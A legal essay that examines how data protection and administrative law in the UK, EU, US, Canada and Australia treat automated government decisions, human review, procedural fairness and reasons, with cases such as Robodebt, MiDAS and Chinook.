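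The ICO explains the stricter test in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should understand the system's logic and limits, take account of the relevant data, and have the authority and discretion to change the outcome. The reviewer must do this for every decision before it takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave some people's cases unchecked. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as human involvement.

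One passage in the draft could leave many government systems outside the rules. The ICO thinks a computer does not make a "decision" when it merely applies a simple rule that a human has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. An agency might argue that its $1,000 limit on write-offs is such a rule, so a human made the decision when setting the limit. In administrative law, the agency would effectively be admitting that it had fettered its discretion. The argument is also doubtful under data protection law, because the Act contains no such exclusion and the ICO lists refusing a benefit among the decisions with legal effects.

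The guidance is not final. The consultation closed on 29 May, and in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, the ICO still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO also plans a statutory code of practice.

The UK rules leave a gap where AI advises and a person decides. Huq points out that the Article 22C safeguards do not apply if there is meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced the outcome. If Mrs Pell's officer thinks seriously about the case but gives great weight to a hardship score, Mrs Pell has no right under Article 22C to be told about the score or to contest the result. She would have both rights if the computer had decided alone. Administrative law fills part of the gap through procedural fairness and the *Tameside* duty to make reasonable inquiries. In the EU, she could also argue that the score was itself the decision,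 as in SCHUFA. UK courts may take that judgment into account but do not have to follow it, because the Court of Justice gave it after the UK left the EU's legal system.

### Where Italy and France put the human

Article 22 lets EU countries authorise automated decisions, and their public law may add conditions. Italian and French courts have approached this differently.

The Italian cases arose from a 2015 school reform. The education ministry used an algorithm to assign teachers to posts around the country. Some had to move far from home while lower-ranked colleagues got the places they had wanted, and nobody could explain why. In April 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled for a group of teachers in judgment 2270. It welcomed automation for large, standardised procedures, but held that the rule in the software must be knowable and that a court must be able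 to review it in full.

In three judgments that December, beginning with number 8472, the Council saw no reason in principle to limit algorithms to decisions that involve no discretion. Drawing partly on the GDPR, it required the process to include a person who could check the automated result and confirm or reject it. It also required that people be able to know that an algorithm was used and understand how it worked, and that the algorithm not discriminate. A human check alone would not have satisfied the Council, because an official who cannot understand why an algorithm sent a teacher from Naples to Milan cannot properly confirm the decision.

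In decision 2018-765 DC of June 2018, the French Constitutional Council upheld a law that let the administration make individual decisions solely by algorithm. The senators who challenged the law argued that officials would be giving up their power to assess individual cases. The Council upheld it because of the law's conditions. The administration must disclose that it used an algorithm and, on request, explain the main features of how it worked. It may not use sensitive data. If the person affected asks the administration to reconsider, it may not rely on the algorithm alone.

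The Council also required the administration to understand its system well enough to explain in detail to the person affected how it had been applied. An algorithm that can revise its own rules without the administration's control and approval therefore cannot be the sole basis of a decision. The law also allowed algorithms to apply only the legal rules in force, so it would not have permitted a program like Robodebt.

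The Italian court required a human to be involved in the process, whereas French law can allow decisions without human involvement until someone objects. The French approach more openly reflects what happens in a busy office, but it protects only people who know they can object and manage to do so.

### Two hundred scores a day

Suppose an official approves 200 hardship scores in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, an average of two minutes and 15 seconds each. But she spends only about five seconds on each of the 150 "low" scores, which mean that the debt stands. This leaves her about eight minutes and 45 seconds for each of the other 50 people, whose files she reads properly.

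Under the GDPR, the 150 quick approvals are probably token reviews. If so, those refusals are solely automated, and the agency needs a law that authorises them and provides safeguards. In Germany, section 35a would rule them out altogether. The other 50 refusals are easier to defend but still open to challenge. If the official reads each file and still follows the score nearly every time, a claimant could use SCHUFA to argue that the official draws strongly on the score. The agency would need evidence that the official had her own reasons to agree.

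The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment, describes almost the same situation in the UK. A hiring manager is trained to review every candidate but only glances at those the software marks "red" before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager gives other candidates real consideration. By that reasoning, the official has made no meaningful contribution to the 150 refusals. If they involve no sensitive data, the UK GDPR permits them, but the agency owes those 150 people the four safeguards. The agency may not know which people they are, because its records show the same click for all 200, so it would be sensible to offer the safeguards to all 200.

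Italy's Council of State did not have to decide whether a five-second review is enough. The official can reject a score, which might satisfy a literal reading of the December judgments. But an official who never looks at the file is hardly checking anything, and the agency would also have to show that the scoring method was understandable.

In France the agency might not need the official. If its program followed fixed rules, used no sensitive data and met the other conditions, it could issue all 200 decisions automatically and have someone reconsider any that people challenged. A machine-learning program would be harder to justify. The French decision excludes systems that change their own rules unsupervised. That does not necessarily cover a model that the agency trains once and then leaves unchanged, but the agency would still have to explain in detail how the model rated Mrs Pell's hardship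 as "low".

### Do the rules encourage nominal humans?

Human involvement can remove a decision from the scope of the special rules, so an organisation has a reason to hire a reviewer who does very little. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, argues that to avoid the GDPR's protections companies "merely need to institute human review departments", whose staff take the blame but have no power. Clyde adds that an organisation with enough staff to review every decision properly would not need automation. Galetta and Hofmann make a similar point about officials who are only "pushing the final button". These officials often cannot search all the databases again by hand.

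The usual reply is that regulators and courts look at what the human did. Uber told the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that people were involved in its decisions about drivers. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* reports that in 2023 the court found these people's reviews were only symbolic. Later that year, Uber was ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply. The ICO has long taken the same approach. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) quotes the ICO's warning that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output.

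In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority imposed a much larger fine, €824,990,000, on Uber for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, reports that the authority found no human intervention at all. Uber disputes part of this and maintains that it never automated permanent deactivations, according to a news report carried by Euronext. The fine is weaker evidence for this reply because the authority did not have to decide whether a person had done enough.

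The reply is legally right, because a nominal human satisfies neither the EU nor the UK test. But somebody has to find out that the human is nominal. Most employers in the ICO's recruitment study believed that their managers were meaningfully involved, but the evidence suggested that the software was often deciding alone. The ICO had already warned against rubber-stamping in its guidance for years. A rejected candidate sees only the rejection and Mrs Pell sees only a letter, so neither can tell whether anyone spent five seconds or nine minutes on the case.

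Agencies are probably more tempted to add a nominal human reviewer in the EU, where doing so may appear to free them from a prohibition. In the UK, an agency that has statutory authority to automate and uses no sensitive data would avoid only the duty to provide the four safeguards. Providing them might be cheaper than paying someone to click 200 times a day.

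## What does a fair procedure require when a computer decides?

Some data protection rights depend on whether a person or a program made the decision. The duty of procedural fairness applies either way, and a conscientious official can still breach it. If nobody shows Mrs Pell her employer's wage record, she cannot point out the tax, even if the officer spends an hour on the file. A fair procedure therefore normally includes showing the person the evidence against them, as well as giving them notice, a chance to respond and an unbiased decision-maker.

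### How much procedure is enough?

The United States Constitution bars government from taking a person's property without due process of law, and American courts treat benefits that a statute grants as a kind of property. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the federal government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reading his medical reports, and he argued that it owed him a hearing first. The Supreme Court held that courts should weigh three things:

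1. the private interest that the government's action affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of it, and how much a further safeguard would probably reduce that risk;
3. the government's interest, including what the safeguard would cost.

Mr Eldridge lost. The Court thought that such decisions rested mainly on doctors' reports, which he could answer in writing, and that a full hearing afterwards was enough. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, it had required a hearing before a state cut off welfare, because the recipient might have nothing else to live on.

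To see how the balance works for a program, suppose that Mrs Pell's agency sends out 10,000 demands for $1,200 and that 2,000 are wrong because of the tax mistake. Writing to everyone first, to show them the income figure and ask them to correct any error, would cost $10 a person, or $100,000. If half the people with false debts replied, the agency would avoid 1,000 false demands totaling $1.2 million. No court does the sum this precisely, and more than money is at stake, but the extra letter looks well worth sending. Automation also makes such letters cheap, so an agency has less excuse for not sending them.

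Canadian courts use a similar list, from *Baker v. Canada* (1999). They consider the nature of the decision, the statutory scheme, the decision's importance to the person, the person's legitimate expectations, and the agency's own choice of procedure. Australian and English courts have no standard list, but they too adjust the duty of fairness to the statute and the circumstances.

### Notice: Michigan's fraud questionnaires

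In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a program called MiDAS to look for fraud in unemployment benefit claims going back six years. Several claimants sued the officials responsible. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, described the process as the claimants alleged it, because at that stage it had to assume their account was true.

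1. The program compared claimants' records with their employers'. It also averaged a person's quarterly earnings across the weeks, much as Robodebt averaged annual ones, and treated a week in which the person had reported no income as fraud.
2. It posted a questionnaire to the person's online account, which many people had stopped using. The form asked whether they had intentionally given false information and why they had thought they were entitled to benefits. One of the possible answers was "I needed the money". The form did not explain what the agency suspected.
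3. If the person chose certain answers, or did not reply within ten days, the program made a finding of fraud.
4. The agency demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of four times as much. At that rate, Mrs Pell's $1,200 would become $6,000.

The court held that this would violate due process, because people were entitled to notice and a hearing before they lost anything. The right to appeal within 30 days did not help those who learned of the finding after the deadline. The officials argued that no earlier case had involved a computer system like this one, but the court thought the established rules about benefits and wages had given them fair warning.

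The evidence later weakened the claim. The judge refused to let the case proceed as a class action, and the agency had sent each of the four remaining claimants a questionnaire and two notices. Their benefits had already ended when the program accused them, and the state took money from them only months or years later. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute* (2023), the Sixth Circuit gave the last two supervisors immunity because it was not clearly established that such forms were inadequate in that situation. The court left open whether the forms were constitutional. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan had earlier found that the forms gave people inadequate notice that they were accused of fraud.

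Claimants did better in the state courts. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held by four votes to three that people could seek damages from the state for a breach of Michigan's own due process clause. According to the complaint, the agency notified Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency took his tax refund the following June without waiting to consider his protest. In September it accepted that he had been entitled to his benefits and returned the money. Claimants waited nearly nine years for a settlement, according to an explainer from the University of Michigan (2024).

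### What investigators added

Michigan's records allow a rare comparison between a program working alone and a program with human help. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and then reviewed 62,784 earlier ones that nobody had appealed. It reported the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

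| How the agency made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Program, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

A higher and better-known error rate, 93 per cent, comes from an earlier review, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), that covered only some of the automated cases. The figure still circulates, for example in Route Fifty's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026), which is about food benefits.

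The error rate was about half as high where an investigator was involved, but the program may have referred a different kind of case to investigators, so they may not account for the whole difference. And 44 per cent is still a terrible error rate for accusations of fraud. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the Michigan agency's interim report on the cases with staff involvement, partly explains the errors. In 72 per cent of the reversals at that point, the agency had averaged someone's quarterly wages, so staff had often let through the same kind of mistake that Australian officials let through in Robodebt.

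In most of the reversed cases in both groups, the person had been overpaid but had not meant to defraud anyone. The program often identified the overpayment correctly but misjudged the person's intent. Wage records are poor evidence of what someone was thinking when they filled in a form. A second official reading the same records can't judge intent much better, so the agency needed to tell the person specifically what it was accusing them of and listen to the reply.

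### Disclosure and a real chance to respond: Idaho

Idaho pays for care that lets adults with developmental disabilities live at home instead of in an institution. Each year an assessor visits, records how much help the person needs with tasks such as eating and dressing, and enters the answers into a computer. A budget program starts from a fixed sum and adjusts it. For one woman, it started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, and added $8,881.87 because of where she lived. It then made further changes and put the total in a notice.

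After the state cut some of these budgets, participants sued. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the US District Court for the District of Idaho applied the *Mathews* test and found fault with almost every stage.

The court rejected the state's proposed new notice, which let an assessor tick a box to indicate that she had "verified" an improvement without explaining how. A man whose budget fell because he could supposedly now dress himself would not know who had said so, and could not dispute it.

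Participants also could not use some of the evidence in their appeals. For part of the assessment, the assessor used a 20-page booklet to score how well a person did tasks such as copying a circle. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars, and the assessor had to copy and add up the scores by hand. The state let people look at particular questions but not copy them, and hearing officers refused to make the state produce the booklet for appeals. The publisher feared that copying would reduce its sales and that people would learn the answers. The judge thought the risk of error mattered more, and suggested disclosing only the relevant pages under a confidentiality order.

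Many participants could not have responded even with the booklet. Almost 39 per cent had no legal guardian, and one coordinator testified that most of her clients could not read the notice. The court held that the state must get a competent person to commit to helping the participant before it confirmed a budget cut. The state also had to define "health and safety", the test for a larger budget, which two managers had been applying using their own judgement.

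Finally, the court examined the program itself. The state had started with 3,512 past records to build it but could use only 733, about a fifth. One of the discarded records gave a participant's budget as $24 million. State officials estimated that the program would give 10 to 15 per cent of participants too little, which is between 360 and 540 people, and they had never checked. The state replied that the average participant did not spend the whole budget, but that did not help someone whose budget was too small. The state had also abolished a step in which a person reconsidered the program's figure. While that step existed, 62 per cent of budgets went up after reconsideration.

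The judge held that the unreliable program violated due process, and ordered a plan to improve and regularly test it. The ruling goes further than the usual idea of a fair hearing because it treats the tool's accuracy as part of the procedure. It has also proved hard to enforce. The ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a page by the claimants' lawyers, reports that a 2016 settlement required a new system, that the state still has no fair one, and that the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up progress.

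### Secret scores: Houston

From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated teachers partly by how much their pupils' test results had improved compared with the Texas average. It wanted to keep no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores with software that it kept secret even from the district, so the district could have shown teachers their scores but not how to check them.

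In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas refused to dismiss the teachers' due process claim. Nobody at the district verified the teachers' scores. Teachers could not reproduce their own scores, and neither could their expert, who had far more access to the code. Correcting one teacher's score required paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which could change every other teacher's score.

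The judge relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. Their urine samples no longer existed, so the men could not have them retested. An appeal court held that this was unfair, even though the men had been able to question the laboratory's director. Similarly, the teachers needed a way to check the scores.

The district replied that a hearing officer could treat the score as only one factor. The judge wrote that, given the district's own targets, it "beggars belief" that an officer could freely disregard the score. In American law, a human decision-maker can make a difference if the score really is one factor among several. The judge noted that Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed a secret risk score in criminal sentencing in 2016 because the score did not determine the sentence.

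The judge did not order SAS to reveal its trade secrets. If the district could not respect due process while using secret software for high-stakes decisions, it would have to stop using the software for them. This is a sensible answer to the common objection that software is commercially confidential, since an agency chooses what it buys. But the ruling only allowed the claim to go to trial, and the teachers' other arguments, including that the scores were irrational, failed. The parties settled in October 2017, according to Education Week (2017). The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement effectively ended dismissals based on these scores in Houston, because the district had no contractor able or willing to meet the court's standards.

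### Must the person know that a computer was involved?

Courts in Australia, England, Canada and the United States have not recognised a general right, as part of procedural fairness, to be told that a computer took part in a decision. What the person needs to know depends on what the computer contributed. If the computer only multiplied thirty weeks by $40, Mrs Pell needs to know the income figure and the rule, but not the name of the program. If it rated her hardship as "low" and the officer relied on that, the rating is evidence against her, and she needs to know that it exists, what information went into it and how reliable it is.

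English law gives some support for going further. In *Eisai* (2008), the body that advises the National Health Service on medicines had used a spreadsheet model to decide whether an Alzheimer's drug was worth its cost. It gave the manufacturer a version that the company could read but not run. The Court of Appeal held that fairness required a working copy, because the company could not otherwise test how the result changed with different assumptions. The case concerned consultation with a well-resourced company, and a court might not extend it to every benefit claimant. But the government could cheaply build a simple version, a web page where Mrs Pell could change the income figure and see the debt disappear.

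An official who ignores the score may still have to tell the person affected about it. In the Australian case of *VEAL* (2005), a refugee tribunal received a letter making serious allegations against an applicant, did not tell him, and said that it had given the letter no weight. The High Court held that the tribunal should still have told him the substance of the allegations. By the same reasoning, if a screen shows Mrs Pell's officer a credible and relevant fraud warning, the agency should probably tell Mrs Pell about it, even if the officer sincerely believes that the warning did not affect the decision.

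Canada's Federal Court has been less demanding. Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian businessman, wanted a work permit to start a company installing lifts. An officer refused, partly because Haghshenas forecast a first-year profit of more than $540,000 without evidence of any clients. Haghshenas argued that artificial intelligence had made the decision through Chinook, software that visa officers use. In *Haghshenas v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), Justice Brown found that an officer had made the decision, although AI had assembled some of the input, and held that the use of AI was irrelevant to procedural fairness. Fairness also required little because foreigners have no unqualified right to enter Canada.

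The result is easy to defend because the officer objected to Mr Haghshenas's own business plan, which he had every chance to improve. The immigration department also maintains that Chinook neither uses AI to make decisions nor recommends any, according to the International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*. Justice Brown's reasoning is weaker. He thought that setting aside a reasonable decision because of AI would "elevate process over substance", but procedural fairness is about process. If software had flagged Mr Haghshenas as likely to overstay and the officer had relied on the flag, the officer's role in the decision would not answer a complaint that Mr Haghshenas never saw the flag.

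Later applicants have had little more success. In *Mehrara* (2024), another challenge involving Chinook, the court again considered how much a person is entitled to know about such tools. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* sums up its answer as "not much at all". In a further case before the Federal Court of Canada, applicants pointed out that the department does not keep some of the records Chinook produces, so a judge cannot see what the officer saw. HR Insider's *Is a Decision Maker's Use of AI Unfair* describes Canadian law on the subject as still in its infancy.

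*Barre* (2022), which Daly discusses on Administrative Law Matters, is a more promising Canadian case. Two women lost their refugee status after the government produced photographs suggesting they were really Kenyans who had come to Canada as students. They suspected that the match came from facial recognition software, which is notoriously unreliable for Black women. The Federal Court set the decision aside, mostly because the decision-maker had not adequately explained why it refused to look into this. The *Baker* factors help reconcile the two cases, because refugee status matters far more to a person than a work permit. The match was also the evidence against the women, whereas nobody showed that Chinook had contributed anything against Mr Haghshenas.

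Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires more notice and explanation as a system's likely impact increases. It is not binding law, and Daly objects that it puts too little emphasis on giving people a chance to respond. The directive also rates systems partly by whether their effects are reversible. Daly suggests that Robodebt might not have counted as high-impact, since the government could always give the money back.

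### Can a program be biased in law?

Lawyers and statisticians mean different things by bias. In law, an official is actually biased if she has made up her mind and nothing could change it. Claimants can rarely prove that, so courts also set aside decisions that merely look biased. Australian courts do so if a fair-minded observer might reasonably think the decision-maker might not be impartial. English courts look for a real possibility of bias. For a statistician, a model is biased if its errors tend in one direction, whether or not anyone intended it.

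Suppose the hardship program learned from old decisions by officials who seldom believed widows, so it rates widows' hardship too low. Huggins argues that both evidence and legal doctrine make it hard for claimants to bring this kind of skew within the rule against bias. Mrs Pell has one letter, and the pattern would appear only across thousands of cases that she cannot see. Even if she had the figures, a court might conclude that the program was inaccurate but not partial, because it has no mind that could be closed to her case and no stake in the outcome.

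A claimant might do better to focus on the official who used the program. In *Baker*, Mavis Baker, a Jamaican woman with a mental illness and several children, had asked to stay in Canada on humanitarian grounds. A junior immigration officer wrote hostile notes about her, and a more senior officer decided her case. Canada's Supreme Court set the decision aside because everyone with a significant role in a decision must be impartial, including a subordinate who only makes a recommendation. In *CNY17* (2019), Australia's High Court went further, finding an appearance of bias by three votes to two because a department had sent a reviewer irrelevant and damaging material about an asylum seeker, even though the reviewer did not openly rely on it.

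A skewed hardship score on an officer's screen could have much the same effect as the hostile notes or the damaging file. Courts have not settled this, and a score that is relevant but inaccurate would be harder to attack than the material in *CNY17*. If the argument succeeds, adding an official to the process could open an agency's decision to a bias challenge, because the law of bias requires a mind that could be influenced.

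Other rules can address skewed results even when no human mind is involved. In *Bridges*, British equality law required the police to investigate whether their software was biased, and the Idaho court applied due process to a program that was simply unreliable. The people involved with a program can also still be biased. The Idaho claimants complained that the department had been speaking privately to hearing officers, and the judge dropped the issue only after the department promised that nobody would discuss pending appeals.

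### Does the old law stretch far enough?

Huggins contrasts her view with that of the American scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr, who think that government use of machine learning can fit comfortably within existing law. The American cases give them good support. Judges applied a test from 1976 and a precedent about urine samples to cases about a budget program, a secret score and a fraud detector. Breath-testing machines are also a familiar model for handling technology that few officials understand. As the Houston judge noted, states have procedures to check that these machines work. A driver can challenge a reading without studying chemistry, and an agency could similarly test its programs and publish the results.

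Huggins accepts that a well-designed system may comply with the law, but argues that the remaining gaps, especially over bias, are too systematic for judges to fill one case at a time, so legislation has to help. Her argument about bias is stronger than the Idaho and Houston cases suggest, because the people in both cases knew that a program had scored them and obtained enough evidence to challenge it. Daly points out that a court in judicial review normally sees only the information that was before the decision-maker, which rarely includes anything about how the software behaves.

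Existing law covers Mrs Pell's complaint about the wage record. If a skewed program also rated her hardship as "low", that law might well entitle her to see the rating and dispute it, but she would first have to find out that the rating existed.

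## Must the reasons explain what the computer did?

Mrs Pell would most naturally learn about a hardship rating from her refusal letter. Whether the agency has to mention the rating there, or give any reasons at all, depends on the country and often on the statute.

### When an agency owes reasons

Australian judges have declined to create a general duty to give reasons. In *Public Service Board of NSW v Osmond* (1986), a public servant who had missed a promotion appealed to the board that ran the state's public service. The board rejected his appeal without giving reasons, and the High Court held that it did not have to give any. Chief Justice Gibbs found it hard to see how fairness "can be affected by what is done after the decision has been made" (quoted in Pittard 2012).

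An official who knows she will have to explain a refusal may take more care over it. But the High Court of Australia held in *Osmond* that there is no free-standing common-law duty to give reasons. *Reconsidering Osmond*, an article written some thirty years later, argues that the modern law of natural justice gives the Court a sound basis for reconsidering that rule. The Court has not done so, and it repeated the rule in *Wingfoot v Kocak* (2013).

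Australians therefore depend on statutes such as the 1977 Act, which covers many federal decisions. Under section 13, a person can ask the decision-maker for a written statement of the findings of fact, the evidence for them and the reasons for the decision. A paper from the ACT Law Society (1989) called the duty to give reasons, together with freedom of information, "a dramatic advance".

The statute also determines how much detail the reasons need, as the Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 200* (2013) explains in discussing *Wingfoot*. In that case, a panel of doctors had answered three questions about a worker's neck injury. The High Court held that the panel had to set out its "actual path of reasoning" in enough detail for a court to see whether the panel had made an error of law. The word "actual" matters for automated decisions because an official can often think of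 an acceptable reason for a result that a program reached in some other way.

The United Kingdom has no general duty to give reasons either. Lord Sales, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, said in a lecture that the duty may come from a statute or from what fairness requires in the particular case (Sales (2025), in *AI and Public Law*). In *Doody* (1993), the Home Secretary had set the minimum time some prisoners with life sentences would spend in prison, without telling them why. The House of Lords held that he had to show "how his mind is working". That decision affected years of a person's liberty, whereas fairness alone might require much less explanation of a decision about a small allowance.

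In Canada, reasons are central to whether a decision is lawful. In *Vavilov* (2019), an official had cancelled the citizenship of Alexander Vavilov, the Toronto-born son of two Russian spies. The Supreme Court held that a judge who asks whether a decision is reasonable should start with the decision-maker's reasons and look for a rational chain of analysis that fits the facts and the law. If the decision-maker owed reasons, those reasons must justify the outcome themselves, even if somebody could have justified it another way. The more that is at stake for the person, the more the reasons must do to justify the decision.

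*Vavilov* can help applicants who know very little about the software. The applicants in *Mehrara* learned almost nothing about the visa tool Chinook, but they still won because the officer had not engaged with their detailed evidence. Karas (2026) observes in *AI and accountability* that Canadian applicants have generally failed when they attacked automation as a whole and done better when they attacked specific defects in an officer's reasoning.

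### Two letters about the same refusal

Suppose that Mrs Pell applies for the heating allowance again the next winter, and the same program refuses her. The agency could explain how its system works, which facts settled her case, or why the law requires a refusal on those facts. These are separate explanations, and an agency can provide one without the others. Here is a letter that contains only a description of the system:

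> Your application for the heating allowance was unsuccessful. We use an automated system to assess every application fairly and consistently. The system found that you do not meet the eligibility criteria.

Mrs Pell cannot tell from this whether the problem is her age, her income or a missing form. A technical paper about the software would not help her either, because it would be equally true of every other applicant. An adequate letter could still be short:

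> We have refused your application for the heating allowance. The Act provides the allowance for people over 65 whose weekly income is below $600. You are over 65, but we found that your weekly income is $640. Your employer reported that it paid you $2,560 before tax in the four weeks to 31 May, and we divided that by four. A computer program compared the result with the limit. No official considered your application. If you think our figure is wrong or that we have misread the Act, you can ask for a review within 28 days.

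The second letter gives adequate reasons, but the decision is still unlawful. The Act counts income after tax, so Mrs Pell qualifies. Anyone who compares the letter with the Act can now see the mistake, so she can prove it without seeing the code.

Some decisions need even less explanation. In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), the American law professor Frank Pasquale accepts that a simple description is enough when a camera films a driver passing a red light. A refusal to write off a debt needs more, because it involves discretion. The agency would have to explain why hardship did not persuade it, and "the program rated your hardship as low" does not explain why the rating was low.

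### Reasons written after the machine has decided

Suppose Mrs Pell receives the first letter and asks for proper reasons. An official opens her file, sees the refusal and looks for something to support it. He notices that she never sent a bank statement, and writes that she failed to prove her income. That might have been a good reason to refuse her, but the program did not check for bank statements, and nobody refused her on that ground.

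A deeming provision, which treats a program's output as the Secretary's decision, makes this problem almost unavoidable. Section 13 of Australia's 1977 Act requires the person who made the decision to give reasons, so the Secretary must explain a decision she may never have heard of. She can do so honestly only by finding out what the program did.

Courts developed their rules about reasons given after a decision in cases where people made the decisions. In the English case of *Ermakov* (1996), a man told Westminster council that harassment had driven his family from their home in Greece. The council refused to house him because it was not satisfied that the harassment had happened. After the man went to court, the housing officer gave evidence that he had accepted the story but thought the family could reasonably have stayed. The Court of Appeal would not let the council replace one reason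 with another, and set the decision aside. An authority may use later evidence to clarify its reasons and, in exceptional cases, to correct or add to them, for example if a typist left out some words.

American federal courts apply a similar rule, named after *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, had stopped a company's managers from profiting from shares they bought during its reorganisation. It relied on principles from earlier court judgments, but the Supreme Court thought those principles did not go that far. In court, the Commission's lawyers defended the order on the basis of the Commission's expertise. The Court refused to consider this argument, because it could uphold the order only on the grounds the Commission had used when making it.

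The Supreme Court applied the rule again in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). In 2017 the Department had ended a programme that protected from deportation about 700,000 people who came to the United States as children. Its memorandum rested on advice that the programme was unlawful. The next year a new secretary wrote a second memorandum that added policy reasons. The Court disregarded the new reasons because the Department had chosen to defend its old decision instead of making a new one.

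An agency can avoid the rule by deciding again. The Commission reconsidered the *Chenery* case, reached the same result for better reasons, and won in the Supreme Court in 1947. Mrs Pell's official could likewise reconsider her application himself, if he has the power, and explain his own decision, but he may not present his reasons as the reasons for the program's decision.

Canadian courts apply the same limit to government lawyers. In *Bista* (2026), a woman from Nepal wanted to study digital marketing in Montreal. A visa officer listed the relevant factors and then simply stated that she had not shown how the course would advance her career or that she would leave Canada afterwards. The Federal Court sent the case back because the lawyers' explanation could not replace the officer's, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Federal Court remits case*.

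### When later evidence is allowed

A court may accept an explanation even if it was written after the decision. An Australian official always writes a section 13 statement afterwards, because the person has to ask for it, but the statement must truthfully record the original reasons. In the United States, *Camp v. Pitts* (1973) allows a court to ask officials for more explanation if their first one was too brief to review, but the court must still judge the decision on its original basis.

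The same distinction can apply to software. A log from the night of the refusal that contains the figure $640 and the rule "before tax" is evidence of what happened. If the agency kept the old version of the program and the old data, it could also produce evidence by running the program again. But an official who looks at the result and works out why it makes sense is supplying a new reason, even if he is sincere.

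Later evidence can also count against an agency. In 2019 the US Supreme Court rejected the government's reason for asking about citizenship in the census, because internal records showed the reason was contrived. If a log shows that the program refused Mrs Pell at 2.14 am and the official first opened her file nine days later, his account of why he refused her cannot be true.

Sales suggests that British courts should in principle be more willing to accept later reasons for automated decisions, because having to give reasons immediately may slow a system down. He adds that courts should examine such reasons carefully, especially if the responsible official cannot explain the result. His call for careful examination is more convincing than his argument for accepting later reasons. A program that follows fixed rules already has the figures it used and can easily print them in the letter. A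 machine-learning model may indeed be unable to produce reasons immediately, but an official who writes them later is then more likely to be guessing.

### The right to an explanation in the European Union

Data protection law gives people in the EU a separate right to an explanation. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a person subject to a solely automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman identified as CK a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and claimed that the rest was a trade secret. The score it sent her indicated that her credit was very good, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

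An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should receive the mathematical formula, the values the company had assigned to her, and a list of other scores from the six months on either side of hers, so that she could check the explanation. The Court of Justice instead held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy that right. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

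The Court held that if a company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person requesting it may see. Austrian law normally refused access in such cases, and the Court held that EU law does not allow such a general exclusion.

Mrs Pell could read an explanation of this sort, but she might not be able to check it. In CK's case, for example, the company's account was simple and apparently wrong. The Court lets an authority or a judge see the confidential details, but this protects only people who complain.

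The right also concerns the program's logic, not whether that logic is lawful. An agency could truthfully tell Mrs Pell that an income of $599 would have changed the result, and she would be baffled because her take-home pay is $580. Administrative law would still be needed to establish the rule that the program was supposed to apply. If an official had a meaningful part in the decision, the agency could argue that the right recognised in this judgment does not apply. A duty to give reasons under national law would still apply.

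### When a language model writes the reasons

Officials can now ask a language model to write the justification as well as recommend the result. Pasquale describes a plan in Nevada to use a Google system for unemployment benefit appeals. The system would read the transcript and evidence, recommend an outcome and draft a ruling, which a human referee would then sign or revise. The state hoped to cut the time for each ruling from three hours to five minutes. Nevada's courts generally cannot replace a referee's findings of fact with their own, so a fact the system invented could survive court review if the referee missed it.

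Pasquale argues that in many cases a human should have to state the reasons in response to the affected person's arguments. He relies partly on *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), an Australian case about a proposed bridge to Hindmarsh Island. A statute required the minister for Aboriginal affairs to consider submissions about a site that Aboriginal women regarded as sacred. The minister relied on a summary, and the Full Federal Court held that this was not enough. Justice Kiefel explained that a minister who reads only a summary considers "someone else's view" of the submissions.

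Pasquale also objects that a language model only predicts the next word and cannot appreciate what a refusal would mean to somebody. His argument does not depend on this claim, which would become less persuasive as models improved. Even if a model reasoned perfectly, its draft would not record the reasoning of the person the statute authorised to decide.

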